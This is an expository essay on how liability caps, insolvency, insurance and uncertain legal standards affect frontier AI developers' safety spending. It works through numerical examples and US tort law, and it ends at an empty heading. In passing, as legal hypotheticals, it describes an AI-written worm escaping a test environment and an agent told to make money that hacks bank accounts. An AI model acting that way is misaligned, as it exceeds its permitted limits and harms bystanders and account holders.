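# Capped, Predictable Penalties and Open-Ended Liability: Their Effects on AI Developers' Safety Spending

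## How liability gives a firm a reason to spend on safety

In accident law, liability is the duty to pay for harm one has caused. People injured by a company's product or activity can sue the company for damages. The government can also fine it for breaking a safety rule, often before anyone gets hurt. The prospect of either payment gives the company a reason to spend money on prevention. Economists use "care" or "precaution" for any spending that makes harm less likely or less severe. For a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, this includes testing a model for dangerous abilities and building safeguards against misuse.

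The central idea of the economics of accident law is that a firm that has to pay for the harm it causes will reduce that harm wherever doing so costs less than paying. How strong this incentive is depends on the form of the payment. Legislators can set fines whose size a developer knows years ahead, or they can leave the matter to lawsuits, in which a jury might award nothing or more than the company is worth. The economics of accident law provides the tools for comparing the two. Jeremy Bentham worked out much of the underlying logic of deterrence in the eighteenth century, but the subject then lay largely dormant until the 1960s and 1970s (Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*).

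### The legal terms

Most accident suits fall under tort law, which judges have developed case by case and legislatures sometimes amend. Suppose a software agent erases a hospital's records, and restoring them costs $3 million. Under strict liability, the company that made the agent pays the $3 million however carefully it tested the agent. Under negligence, it pays only if a court finds that it took less than reasonable care, for instance by skipping a test that all its competitors run. Negligence is the usual rule. According to Shavell's *Liability for Accidents* (2008), courts keep strict liability mainly for unusually dangerous activities, such as using explosives.

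The $3 million is compensatory damages, which make good the victim's loss. Compensatory damages can also cover pain and suffering, which is harder to put a figure on (Congressional Research Service, 2019). If the company behaved outrageously, a court can add punitive damages to punish and deter. For example, it might add another $6 million because managers knew of the fault and hid it.

A firm pays a civil penalty to the state. A statute sets or limits the amount, and the penalty often applies even if no harm has occurred, so a company that never files a required safety report might owe $500,000 even though its software has hurt nobody. A liability cap is a legal limit on what a firm must pay. With a cap of $1 million, a hospital that lost $3 million would recover $1 million and bear the other $2 million itself.

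### The basic model

A firm budgets for a possible lawsuit as expected liability, which is the probability of having to pay multiplied by the amount the firm would actually pay. In Shavell's illustration, a 10% chance of owing $100,000 counts the same as a certain bill for $10,000, because $10,000 is what the firm would pay on average if it ran that risk many times. This assumes the firm is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about the average. A firm that dislikes risk would prefer the certain bill.

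Now let *x* be the firm's safety spending, *p(x)* the probability of an accident, which falls as *x* rises, and *D* the harm if the accident happens. The full cost to society is

*x + p(x)D*

that is, what the firm spends on prevention plus the harm to expect anyway. The best level of spending makes this sum as small as possible. At that level one more dollar of safety saves exactly one dollar of expected harm (in symbols, *−p′(x)D = 1*). Below it, an extra dollar saves more than a dollar; above it, less.

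Suppose a developer's AI model could cause an accident doing $10 billion of harm, and the developer can choose among five safety programmes. The figures are invented, but the pattern of falling returns is typical of economic models of liability.

| Safety spending | Accident probability | Expected harm | Total cost (also the firm's cost under strict liability) | Firm's cost under negligence, if courts require $50m |
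|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 2% | $200m | $200m | $200m |
| $20m | 1% | $100m | $120m | $120m |
| $50m | 0.5% | $50m | **$100m** | **$50m** |
| $70m | 0.45% | $45m | $115m | $70m |
| $120m | 0.40% | $40m | $160m | $120m |

The first $20 million spent on safety reduces expected harm by $100 million, and the next $30 million reduces it by another $50 million. Beyond that, spending costs more than it saves. Going from $50 million to $70 million, for example, reduces expected harm by only $5 million. So $50 million is the best amount to spend, even though it leaves a one-in-two-hundred chance of a $10 billion accident. Anyone uneasy about that risk has reason to check the $10 billion estimate, which has to count everything lost, including lives. If the true harm were $200 billion, the $120 million programme would be the best choice by the same calculation.

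With no liability, the developer pays only for its own safety programme, so it minimises its costs by spending nothing on safety. Strict liability adds the expected harm to the developer's costs. Those costs then equal society's total costs, so the developer chooses to spend $50 million. For this to work, a court has to measure the harm, but it doesn't need to know anything about AI safety.

Negligence leads to the same level of spending. If courts treat $50 million as reasonable care, a developer that spends less must pay for the full harm when an accident happens, while one that spends $50 million owes nothing. The developer has no reason to spend more and a strong reason not to spend less, since dropping to $20 million would raise its expected costs from $50 million to $120 million. But the court has to work out the best level of care and then observe what the firm actually did. Shavell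 notes that negligence gives firms no incentive to take measures that are hard to build into the standard, such as research and development. Strict liability still rewards these measures, because the firm gains from anything that prevents a payout, whether or not a judge could have thought of it.

Negligence and strict liability also differ in how often they lead a firm to take the risk at all. Suppose each new model needs its own $50 million safety programme, still carries $50 million of expected harm, and brings in $70 million of revenue. Under negligence, a careful developer doesn't pay for the remaining harm, so it makes $20 million and releases the model, while society loses $30 million once the expected harm is counted. Under strict liability, the developer would bear that loss itself and hold the model back. This is a real argument for strict liability, but it assumes that the developer's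 revenue captures the model's full value to everybody. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, object that AI development also brings large benefits to people who never pay the developer, so strict liability could block releases worth having.

This reasoning assumes that the firm expects to pay for all the harm it causes, but often it won't. Victims may never learn what hurt them, or may fail to prove it, and a firm that goes bankrupt stops paying. If the developer in the example expects to escape payment half the time, its expected costs are $70 million if it spends $20 million on safety and $75 million if it spends $50 million, so it spends $20 million. Economists call this underdeterrence, meaning that the firm spends less on safety than the reduction in harm justifies. Overdeterrence means that it spends more than the reduction justifies.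 In this example, awards of twice the harm would leave spending at $50 million, while awards of five times the harm would push it to $70 million. Overdeterrence takes such large awards here because the invented numbers make the returns on safety spending fall sharply just past the best level.

Money spent on avoiding liability doesn't always prevent harm. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that a company worried about negligence suits might avoid investigating its model's risks, because the written record could later help a plaintiff.

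Unlike liability, a fine for unsafe conduct can apply even if nobody is hurt. Suppose a statute orders the $50 million programme and inspectors would catch half of the developers that skip it. A developer that cares only about money will comply if the fine exceeds $100 million, because the expected fine is then more than the cost of the programme. The threat works even if the developer doesn't have $10 billion. But the government has to know beforehand that the $50 million programme is the right one, whereas strict liability leaves that judgment to the developer, which has its own money at stake.

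### Size and predictability

Debates over AI liability usually compare a modest, known fine with a ruinous, unpredictable lawsuit. This comparison mixes size, which depends on whether the law caps what the firm pays, with predictability, which depends on whether the firm can work out before it acts what it would owe for given conduct and a given harm.

The law is predictable if a developer knows it would owe exactly $10 billion after an accident, even though the accident itself is a matter of chance. The law becomes unpredictable when the developer can't tell whether a jury would call its $50 million safety programme reasonable, or whether the award would be $10 billion or $30 billion. Doubt about the required level of care is called legal uncertainty.

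Real regimes exist in all four combinations. Workers' compensation is capped and predictable, so an employer can look up roughly what an injury will cost. Justia's *The Expansion of Tort Liability in the United States* describes how employees hurt on the job previously had to sue, and how the new systems aimed to lower employers' payments while making workers' compensation for injuries automatic.

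State limits on damages for pain and suffering, which Justia lists among the tort reforms of recent decades, are capped and still uncertain. A doctor sued in a state with such a limit knows the most that a jury can award under that heading. Whether the jury will find negligence is as open as it was before. (Lost wages and medical bills usually stay outside the limit, so the cap covers only part of the exposure.)

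A carbon tax is both predictable and open-ended, because the emitter pays a published price on every ton with no cap on the total. The legal scholars Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, call carbon pricing the closest analogue to liability for AI harms, since both make a company bear costs that would otherwise fall on strangers. They explain that the analogy doesn't extend to an actual tax on AI risk because nobody can measure the risk in advance, whereas a court can measure harm that has already happened.

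Ordinary jury trials over new technology are open-ended and uncertain. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features that harmed young users. According to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, thousands of similar suits are pending in the state, and its courts have not yet settled whether a social media feature counts as a product.

A legislature can therefore change how predictable liability is without changing whether it is capped, and vice versa. It could publish a schedule of damages for each kind of injury with no limit on the total, which would help a developer plan without reducing what it owes. It could also cap the total but leave developers uncertain about what reasonable care requires.

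### What existing US law exposes AI developers to

Frontier developers are already exposed to open-ended, uncertain liability, even without a new AI statute. Under US state tort law, a company owes reasonable care to everyone it foreseeably puts at risk, and van der Merwe and colleagues find no reason why developers should be exempt. They think it plausible that a developer would owe damages for negligence in each of three cases. In the first, researchers ask a model to write a computer worm, which escapes the test environment and damages millions of machines. In the second, a user tells a released model to make money, and it hacks into bank accounts. In the third, a criminal builds a worm using a model that its developer released without decent safeguards.

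A court would look at expert opinion, safety statutes and industry custom to judge whether the developer took reasonable care. Falling short of industry custom is strong evidence of negligence. Complying with regulations helps a defendant but does not rule out liability unless a legislature has provided otherwise.

Developers could also face strict liability, in two ways. One is under the doctrine of abnormally dangerous activities. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law, applies the doctrine to uncommon activities that pose a "foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm" even when everyone takes reasonable care, according to the text Lewis & Clark Law School gives its students. Training frontier models is certainly uncommon, since very few companies do it. The parties would argue over how much risk remains after reasonable care, and courts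 rarely classify new activities as abnormally dangerous.

The other route is product liability, which requires the injured person to prove that a commercial seller sold a defective product and that the defect caused the injury, but generally not that the seller was careless, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law*. A claim over an AI system therefore depends on whether the system is a product. In 2024 software was usually not considered one, but in 2025 a federal court in Florida, hearing *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, treated a companion chatbot as a product for claims about its design. OpenAI now describes ChatGPT in court filings as a "software-based service", according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Developers may also invoke free speech, or Section 230, the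 federal statute that shields online services from suits over content that other people post.

Liability is least settled when a third party causes the harm. A woman has sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman who attacked Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. States have split over similar claims against gun manufacturers and could also split over claims against AI developers.

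Lawsuits against AI developers are accumulating before courts have settled how liability law applies to them. In February 2026 a San Francisco court brought together twelve cases alleging that ChatGPT fed users' delusions or encouraged suicide. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts thirteen more complaints against the company on October 13 and 14. Eight came from state attorneys general, who mainly accuse OpenAI of overstating how safe its products were. *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), a brief from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, notes that no federal law specifically requires chatbot companies to test for harms to children. Much of the responsibility for addressing those harms therefore falls to the courts.

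These cases are much smaller than the $10 billion accident in the table. They mostly concern deaths and injuries to particular people, along with consumer deception and the handling of children's data. After a much larger disaster, a plaintiff would still have to trace the damage through the user and any intermediary to the developer's own choices, and van der Merwe and colleagues note that judges sometimes find ways to limit liability they consider enormous or indeterminate. A developer estimating its expected liability for a catastrophe has almost no decided cases to rely on.

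## What a ceiling on payment does to safety spending

Even if a developer can predict exactly what a court would award after an accident, the amount matters because no firm can pay more than it has. If a developer worth $1 billion causes $10 billion of harm, it loses $1 billion and its victims bear the other $9 billion. A statute capping its liability at $1 billion, like the caps legislatures have passed for nuclear accidents and oil spills, would divide the loss the same way.

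Economists therefore often analyse the two together. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest (2003), in *Judgment Proofness Under Four Different Precaution Technologies*, treat legal caps, insolvency and the limited liability of shareholders as one upper threshold on what the firm pays. Call this ceiling *K*. Instead of *x + p(x)D*, the firm then minimises

*x + p(x) min(D, K)*

where min(*D*, *K*) is the harm or the ceiling, whichever is smaller. Any harm above *K* drops out of the firm's calculation.

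### How low the ceiling has to be

Take the developer whose model could cause a $10 billion accident, and assume strict liability. The table shows its expected costs under different ceilings, with its cheapest option in bold. (The $70 million and $120 million programmes are never the cheapest here.)

| Ceiling | Firm's cost if it spends $0 | If it spends $20m | If it spends $50m | Resulting total cost to society |
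|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1bn | **$20m** | $30m | $55m | $200m |
| $4bn | $80m | **$60m** | $70m | $120m |
| $8bn | $160m | $100m | **$90m** | $100m |
| None | $200m | $120m | **$100m** | $100m |

The first $20 million of safety spending lowers the probability of an accident by one percentage point, which is worth it to the developer only if an accident would cost it at least $2 billion. The next $30 million lowers the probability by another half a point, which is worth it only if an accident would cost at least $6 billion. So the developer spends nothing if the ceiling is below $2 billion, $20 million if the ceiling is between $2 billion and $6 billion, and the right amount, $50 million, if the ceiling is $6 billion or more.

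A cap can therefore leave safety spending unchanged or eliminate it, depending on the cap's level. Spending changes in sharp steps because the developer has only a few programmes to choose from. If it could adjust its spending dollar by dollar, any binding cap would reduce spending at least slightly, and a lower cap would reduce it more.

Even the $8 billion ceiling does some harm. It leaves the developer with expected costs of $90 million when the cost to society is $100 million. The developer would find it worthwhile to release a model that brings in $95 million, although society would lose $5 million on it, assuming revenue measures the model's full value.

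The figures in the table are also calculated as if every accident did the same harm. Suppose instead that nine accidents in ten do $2 billion of harm and the tenth does $82 billion. The average is still $10 billion, but with a $10 billion ceiling the developer pays only $2.8 billion on average, so it spends $20 million on safety. If a legislature set the cap at the average harm, it would exclude much of the harm from the rare disasters that account for most of that average.

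### The judgment-proof problem

A firm is judgment-proof if it could owe more than its assets and insurance can pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) is the standard account of how such a firm behaves. Someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 judgment the same as a $30,000 one, and so takes too little care and engages in too much risky activity. For example, an electric utility with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because the utility can't lose more than its $100 million.

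Shavell proved that under strict liability, a firm whose assets are below a certain level takes no care, and above that level its care rises with its assets. Negligence keeps firms careful at lower asset levels, because meeting the court's standard removes the whole expected payment, while under strict liability the same spending only makes the payment less likely. In the example, a developer facing negligence would spend the full $50 million once it had $3 billion to lose, compared with $6 billion under strict liability. The negligence result assumes that the court sets the standard at the right level and that the developer knows what it is.

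A judgment-proof firm also has little reason to insure voluntarily. If the person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of coverage, 70% of the premium would go towards losses that the victims would otherwise bear. Shavell found that a firm that cares only about its average losses would buy no coverage. A firm that dislikes risk might buy some, but only if it had enough assets to protect.

Raising damages does not solve the problem either. Larger awards can make up for the lawsuits that a developer escapes, but they have no effect on one that can't pay the original sum. They can help only where accidents vary in size. Courts could then charge the developer more than the harm after small accidents, when it can still pay, to make up for what it can't pay after large ones.

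### Making a disaster smaller

In the example, safety spending only makes an accident less likely. Much safety work instead limits the damage after something goes wrong. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest cite lifeboats, which don't prevent shipwrecks but save many of the people on board.

Suppose the developer already spends $50 million on prevention, leaving a 0.5% chance of an accident. For another $10 million, it could build an emergency shutdown system that would limit the harm from an accident to $7 billion instead of $10 billion. The system is worth building because it reduces expected harm by $15 million. But a developer whose payment is capped at $7 billion or less would pay the same amount after an accident with or without the system. With an $8 billion cap, the system would save the developer only 0.5% of $1 billion, or $5 million, so the developer wouldn't build it. The cap would have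 to reach $9 billion for the developer's expected savings to cover the system's cost. An $8 billion cap, which didn't reduce prevention spending in the table, would therefore still stop a worthwhile project.

In general the firm pays for such a measure only if

*K ≥ h + x/p*

where *h* is the harm that remains with the measure in place, *x* is its cost and *p* is the probability of an accident. The rarer the accident, the further the ceiling has to stand above the remaining harm. This is a particular problem for catastrophes, which are rare and which a firm may be able to contain even when it can't rule them out.

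Dari Mattiacci and de Geest show that when precautions affect only the size of the harm, a firm under strict liability takes either the right precautions or none. If the harm would still exceed what the firm can pay, making it somewhat smaller saves the firm nothing. When a firm can choose separately how much to spend on preventing accidents and on limiting their harm, it may neglect limiting harm and overspend on prevention. For example, a shipowner who provides no lifeboats loses more in each shipwreck and so has more reason to prevent one.

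### When limited assets raise safety spending

In Shavell's model, care is effort, such as driving attentively, which doesn't reduce the money available to pay victims, but most corporate safety spending does. Beard (1990), in *Bankruptcy and Care Choice*, showed that when care reduces that money, a firm that might go bankrupt can take too much care as well as too little, and that richer firms aren't always more careful.

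*A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers* (Miceli and Segerson, 2002) gives a simple version of the argument. If an accident would bankrupt a firm that has assets *A* and spends *x* on safety, the firm can lose only the remaining *A − x*. It therefore minimises *x + p(x)(A − x)*, where *p(x)* is the probability of an accident. Each dollar spent on safety costs the firm only *1 − p* dollars in expectation, because the firm would have lost that dollar anyway in an accident.

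A firm might have $100 million and a 60% chance of causing $100 million of harm. A safety measure that lowers the chance to 42% costs $20 million, which is more than the $18 million of expected harm it would prevent. Without the measure, the firm has a 40% chance of keeping its $100 million, worth $40 million on average. With it, the firm has a 58% chance of keeping its remaining $80 million, worth $46.4 million. The firm therefore buys the measure, partly with money that would otherwise have gone to victims.

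This result matters much less for unlikely accidents. In the frontier developer's case, the probability of an accident is never more than 2%, so the discount on safety spending is at most two cents on the dollar. That is far too small to offset a ceiling that removes half or more of the harm from the firm's calculation. A legal cap also creates no such discount for a firm that can afford both its safety programme and the capped payment. Beard's argument is therefore a good reason not to assume that every poor firm is careless, but it does little to justify liability caps for rare disasters.

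Miceli and Segerson also suggest that a firm might spend heavily on safety partly to leave itself with too little money to be worth suing. Lawsuits are expensive, so victims won't sue a firm whose remaining assets wouldn't cover the costs of the case.

### Evidence from Texas oil wells

Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied what happened when Texas made it harder for oil and gas firms to escape liability through bankruptcy. A law of June 2001 required drillers to buy a private insurance bond against damage that their own assets couldn't cover. From March 2002, each firm had to comply when it renewed its annual licence. The state regulator assigns the renewal months, so firms couldn't choose when the rule would reach them. This makes it easier to separate the rule's effect from changes in oil prices or drilling conditions.

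The rule drove out small firms. Boomhower's *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"* estimates that it raised the yearly exit rate by about five percentage points, from a base of about 10%. Among the smallest fifth of firms, 28.3% left in the year the rule took effect, up from 16.5% the year before. Among the largest fifth, the share rose only from 7.0% to 7.1%. Output at the smallest four-fifths of firms fell by about 5% once the rule applied to them. In other years, renewing a licence had no measurable effect on output.

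Environmental damage fell too. Before the rule, firms leaving the industry abandoned about 16 wells a month that nobody took responsibility for; afterwards, they abandoned about three. The rate of rule violations fell by about 23%. According to *Risky business* (2019), the American Economic Association's summary of the study, violations of water protection rules fell noticeably among small drillers but did not change meaningfully among large ones.

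The theory predicts this pattern, since small drillers were the most likely to owe more than they could pay. But violations fell partly because some firms became more careful and partly because many of the worst offenders left and larger firms with better records took over most of the lost production. Both changes helped the environment, but only the first is an increase in a given firm's safety effort. The firms were also tiny compared with AI developers. Before the rule, 60% of Texas operators had revenue of less than about $250,000 a year.

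### Evidence from factory pollution

Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, studied a change in the opposite direction, which lowered the ceiling for some large companies. A parent company can usually lose only what it has invested in a subsidiary. Under the federal Superfund law of 1980, however, some appeals courts made a parent pay to clean up a bankrupt subsidiary's toxic site if it had controlled the subsidiary or could have done so. Other courts almost never did. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court set a narrow national rule for when parents are liable, which gave parents in the stricter regions more protection and changed little for the rest.

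Akey and Appel compared factories in the two groups of regions from 1994 to 2003, using data on 6,953 parent companies. Wherever possible they compared factories that had the same parent or used the same chemicals. After the ruling, toxic pollution of the ground rose by 5% to 9% at factories whose parents had gained protection, relative to the others. For factories with publicly traded parents the rise was about 17%. (These percentages are relative to the average of a logarithmic measure, and nearly 85% of the records show no ground pollution at all, so they don't mean that 5% to 9% more waste went into the ground.)

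The factories didn't produce more, but they became about 15% to 17% less likely to make pollution-reducing changes to their production processes, such as modifying equipment. The likelihood of making such changes is close to a direct measure of safety effort. Factories without a parent company showed no increase in pollution, so a general change in the affected regions is unlikely to explain the result.

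The increase was concentrated in subsidiaries that were slow to pay their suppliers, a sign of financial weakness. That fits the theory, because a parent's protection matters only if the subsidiary can't pay for the cleanup itself. The effect was also stronger where the parent was close to financial distress or already had environmental liabilities. *Pollution-Shifting vs. Downscaling* (Bellon and Boualam, 2024) likewise finds that oil and gas firms pollute more intensively as they become more financially distressed.

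Both changes moved behaviour in the direction the formula predicts. Neither was a statutory cap on damages for a single enormous accident, so they are better evidence that ceilings matter than of how much a particular cap would change an AI developer's safety spending. The modest response to *Bestfoods* suggests that a firm's safety spending doesn't necessarily collapse when its owners gain some protection. The subsidiaries still had their own assets at stake and were still subject to other pollution rules.

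### Minimum assets and compulsory insurance

If firms are careless because they have too little to lose, the law can require them to hold more assets. It could, for example, let a company train frontier models only if it has at least $6 billion in assets. In the running example, that would be enough to make the developer spend $50 million on safety, even though it is less than the $10 billion of harm the accident would do.

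However, an asset requirement also shuts out firms whose work is worth the risk. Shavell imagines a chemical plant that could do several million dollars of damage, but so rarely that the expected harm is about $100,000. Requiring $2 million in assets would exclude operators who would be willing to pay the $100,000. In Shavell (2005), *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, the best requirement is always lower than the full harm. A firm with assets just short of the harm already takes almost ideal care, so excluding it prevents very little damage and can stop a useful activity.

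Compulsory insurance lets such a firm operate if it can pay the premium. Shavell gives the example of a person with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, the expected payment is $1,000. If the law requires $500,000 of cover, the premium alone is $5,000, so the person has to weigh more of the expected harm when deciding whether to go ahead.

Insurance's effect on care depends on whether the insurer can see what the policyholder does. If it can, a policyholder who cuts the probability of an accident by a tenth of a percentage point saves $500 in premiums, whereas the same person uninsured would save $100 in expected losses. In the AI example, a developer with $1 billion might have to buy $9 billion of cover. If the premium equalled the expected payout, the developer would pay $180 million without a safety programme and $45 million with the $50 million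 one. The programme would then save $135 million in premiums, which would justify buying it, whereas the risk to the developer's own assets would not.

If the insurer can't observe care, insurance can reduce safety spending. A developer with $4 billion of its own would spend $20 million on safety if uninsured. If the law made it insure the full $10 billion at a premium that didn't depend on its conduct, it would have nothing to lose from an accident and would spend nothing on safety. Partial cover can weaken care too, because paying the premium leaves the firm with less to lose. A minimum asset requirement may work better when insurers can't observe care. The effect of mandatory insurance therefore depends heavily on how well insurers can price and monitor the risks of frontier AI. Trout (2025), who works for an AI insurance company, argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* that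 a carefully designed mandate for catastrophic risks could make AI developers safer.

Two of Shavell's qualifications matter for companies. First, a firm that can borrow against its future profits can pay for insurance even if it has few assets today, so compulsory insurance is less likely to exclude worthwhile businesses. Second, these requirements tend to do more harm than good when the people at risk are the firm's own customers, because customers who understand the danger will pay less for a dangerous product. The second point applies much less to bystanders, who have no dealings with the firm and would be among the victims of a large AI accident.

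Lawmakers can also hold parent companies or lenders responsible, as some courts did before *Bestfoods*. This works best when that party has money at stake and can control what the firm does. The threat of prison can influence managers whose company has nothing left to lose, although criminal punishment is costly for society. Direct safety rules also affect firms that couldn't pay for a disaster, but, like negligence liability, they give compliant firms too little reason to turn down risky projects.

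## What an unclear legal standard does to safety spending

In the running example, a developer facing negligence liability spends exactly the $50 million that courts require, because doing so removes the risk of paying damages. But the legal standard is stated only as "reasonable care", and a developer has to choose its safety programme long before a court judges it.

Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, showed that an unclear legal standard can lead a firm to spend less than the best amount (undercompliance) or more than it (overcompliance).

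### Two opposing effects

Let *q(x)* be the probability that a court holds the developer liable after an accident, given that it spent *x* on safety. The developer then minimises

*x + q(x)p(x)D*

where *p(x)* is still the probability of an accident and *D* the harm. If everyone knows that the standard is $50 million, *q* is 100% for any smaller amount and zero from $50 million up. If the standard is unclear, *q* falls more gradually as spending rises.

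Uncertainty about the legal standard weakens the incentive to take care because the developer might escape liability anyway. If the developer has a 60% chance of having to pay, preventing $1 million of expected harm saves it only $600,000. But uncertainty also strengthens the incentive, because extra care makes a finding of negligence less likely. A developer that convinces the court it was careful pays nothing, even for harm its safety programme could not have prevented.

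The table shows two invented legal climates. In one, *q* falls steeply between $50 million and $70 million. In the other, it is nearly flat. (The $120 million programme is never the cheapest, so the table omits it.)

| Safety spending | Expected harm | Steep: chance of liability | Steep: firm's cost | Flat: chance of liability | Flat: firm's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $200m | 100% | $200m | 40% | $80m |
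| $20m | $100m | 100% | $120m | 35% | **$55m** |
| $50m | $50m | 60% | $80m | 30% | $65m |
| $70m | $45m | 10% | **$74.5m** | 25% | $81m |

In the steep case, raising safety spending from $50 million to $70 million prevents only $5 million of expected harm, but it cuts the developer's expected payment from $30 million to $4.5 million, so the developer overspends. In the flat case, raising spending from $20 million to $50 million would prevent $50 million of expected harm, but it would cut the expected payment by only $20 million. That is less than the extra $30 million the developer would have to spend, so it underspends.

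### Which effect wins

Write *b* for the best level of spending. One more dollar of safety lowers the developer's expected payment in two ways. It prevents some harm, which the developer would have paid for with probability *q*, and it lowers *q* itself. At *b*, a further dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm, so the first saving is worth *q(b)* dollars. The second is worth the fall in *q* multiplied by the expected harm that remains. The developer spends past *b* if the two together exceed one dollar, which means that

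*−q′(b)p(b)D > 1 − q(b)*

Here *q′(b)* is how much the chance of liability changes with each extra dollar of spending. It is negative, so the minus sign makes it positive. *p(b)D* is the expected harm that remains when the developer spends *b*, the best amount. The right-hand side is the probability that a developer spending *b* would escape liability. If the left-hand side is smaller than the right, the developer spends less than *b*.

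In the steep case, the chance of liability falls by 50 percentage points over $20 million, or 2.5 points per million. Multiplying by the $50 million of remaining harm gives 1.25, well above the 0.4 on the right. In the flat case the left-hand side is about 0.125 and the right-hand side is 0.7. (These figures are approximate because the developer can't adjust its spending dollar by dollar.)

Calfee and Craswell show that a court's errors can distort safety spending even if the court is as likely to demand too much as too little. If the developer expects the standard to fall around the correct $50 million, with errors following a bell curve, then *q(b)* is one half, and the condition for overspending holds if the standard deviation of the errors is less than about $40 million. With a wider spread, the developer has a reason to spend less than the best amount. In a model where firms' costs of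 care vary, Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci's *Differentiation through Legal Uncertainty* (2024) likewise finds that a little uncertainty makes the average firm spend too much, while a lot makes nearly every firm spend too little.

Compliance depends on how much harm would remain under the best safety programme, as well as on the spread. If that programme removes almost all of the risk, the developer has little liability left to avoid by adopting it, and undercompliance becomes more likely. Calfee and Craswell show that a risk-averse firm leans further towards overcompliance, because it will pay more to lower its chance of liability.

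Overcompliance also depends on the developer being able to pay. Suppose it has only $4 billion to lose. With a clear $50 million standard, it would still spend $50 million. In the steep case above, however, its expected cost would be $60 million if it spent $20 million, $62 million if it spent $50 million and about $72 million if it spent $70 million, so it would spend $20 million. A developer worth $10 billion would overspend under the same uncertain standard, but this one would underspend because it has less to lose.

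### Paying only for the extra harm

These examples assume that a negligent developer pays for the whole accident. A court could instead charge it only for the harm that reasonable care would have prevented. If the standard turned out to be $50 million and the developer had spent $20 million, its expected payment would be $50 million rather than $100 million, because reasonable care would have prevented only half of the expected harm.

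Under this rule, a developer that just misses the standard owes almost nothing, so the incentive to overcomply disappears. At the best level of spending, another dollar spent on safety saves the developer *q(b)* dollars, which is less than a dollar unless liability is certain. Uncertainty therefore leads only to undercompliance. In the steep case, the extra $20 million could save the developer at most the $5 million of harm it prevents, so the developer would stay at $50 million. If it could adjust its spending dollar by dollar, it would spend slightly less.

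According to Calfee and Craswell, courts often limit damages in this way when they know exactly what harm the defendant would have caused if it had complied. When care changes only the probability of an accident, courts sometimes make the careless party pay for all the harm. Both situations could arise with AI. An engineer might be able to show that a missing shutdown system let a computer worm reach ten million machines instead of one million. It would be much harder to show that another month of testing would have stopped the worm from escaping.

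The choice of rule also affects how courts should correct for defendants who escape liability. The traditional advice is to divide the harm by the probability of liability, so that a firm with a 50% chance of escaping pays double when it is held liable. Calfee and Craswell show that this works under uncertain standards only if the firm pays just for the extra harm. If it pays for the whole accident, the right multiplier is always smaller, and it falls below one wherever the firm would otherwise overspend. In the steep case, awards of 60% of the harm would bring the developer's spending back to $50 million. In the flat case, doubling the award would be enough, but the traditional formula would more than triple it.

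To choose such a multiplier, a court would need to know how the chance of liability varies with spending, which the developer is already struggling to guess. Courts could also adjust the standard, requiring somewhat less care where firms overspend and somewhat more where they underspend. But Calfee and Craswell note that very little is known about how changing a standard's wording, such as in jury instructions, changes verdicts.

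### Which kinds of uncertainty hurt firms

So far, the developer has been unsure only about what the law requires. Baker and Raskolnikov's *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* separates this legal uncertainty from three other kinds. Factual uncertainty is about whether a regulator or court will misjudge what the firm did, detection uncertainty is about whether anyone will investigate, and sanction uncertainty is about how large the penalty will be. Baker and Raskolnikov study how each kind affects a risk-neutral firm's costs, whereas Calfee and Craswell study how uncertainty affects the care a firm takes.

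They find that legal and factual uncertainty raise a firm's costs if enforcers concentrate on the worst offenders or if penalties rise with the seriousness of the violation. Their example is a livestock farm that must limit its water pollution. If the law clearly requires the farm to capture 60% of its waste and it does, it pays no penalty. Now suppose the regulator is equally likely to require 40% or 80%. The average requirement is still 60%, but the farm gets no reward for exceeding a 40% standard and falls 20 points short of an 80% standard. In their model, the chance of enforcement equals the shortfall, so the farm would face a 20% chance of a penalty half of the time, or 10% on average. It could adjust by capturing more or less waste, but a slightly larger increase in uncertainty would leave it worse off even then.

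Detection and sanction uncertainty don't have this effect. A firm that cares only about averages is indifferent between a known 10% chance of inspection and one that is equally likely to be 5% or 15%. The same goes for a $1 million fine and one that is equally likely to be $500,000 or $1.5 million. (Awards that might exceed what the firm can pay are a different matter.)

This helps explain why a firm might accept a stricter rule if the rule is clear. In the steep case, the developer spends $70 million on safety and still expects to pay $4.5 million in damages. A clear rule requiring $70 million would cost it less, even though that is more than the best amount. In the flat case, the developer would reject the $70 million rule because it expects to pay only $55 million under the vague standard. Both the developer and society would still prefer a clear $50 million standard to the vague one.

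Baker and Raskolnikov cite a survey in which the accounting firm Grant Thornton asked 2,580 businesses in 35 jurisdictions whether they would accept higher taxes in return for clearer guidance on acceptable tax planning. Three quarters said yes. This result fits the model, but we would also expect it if managers simply dislike risk, and saying yes did not commit a business to paying more tax.

Firms don't always prefer clarity, though. If every violation brings the same penalty and enforcers don't target the worst offenders, more uncertainty can raise or lower a firm's costs. A developer with a 15% chance of liability whatever it did would spend nothing on safety. Its expected penalty would be $30 million, less than the $50 million it would spend to meet a clear standard.

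A vague standard can also help a firm that needs approval in advance. Baker and Raskolnikov consider a cautious regulator that is more likely to approve a proposal the further it exceeds what the regulator thinks the law requires. The firm gains if the requirement turns out to be very low, but if it turns out to be very high, the firm loses no more than it would from an ordinary rejection.

### How people respond in experiments

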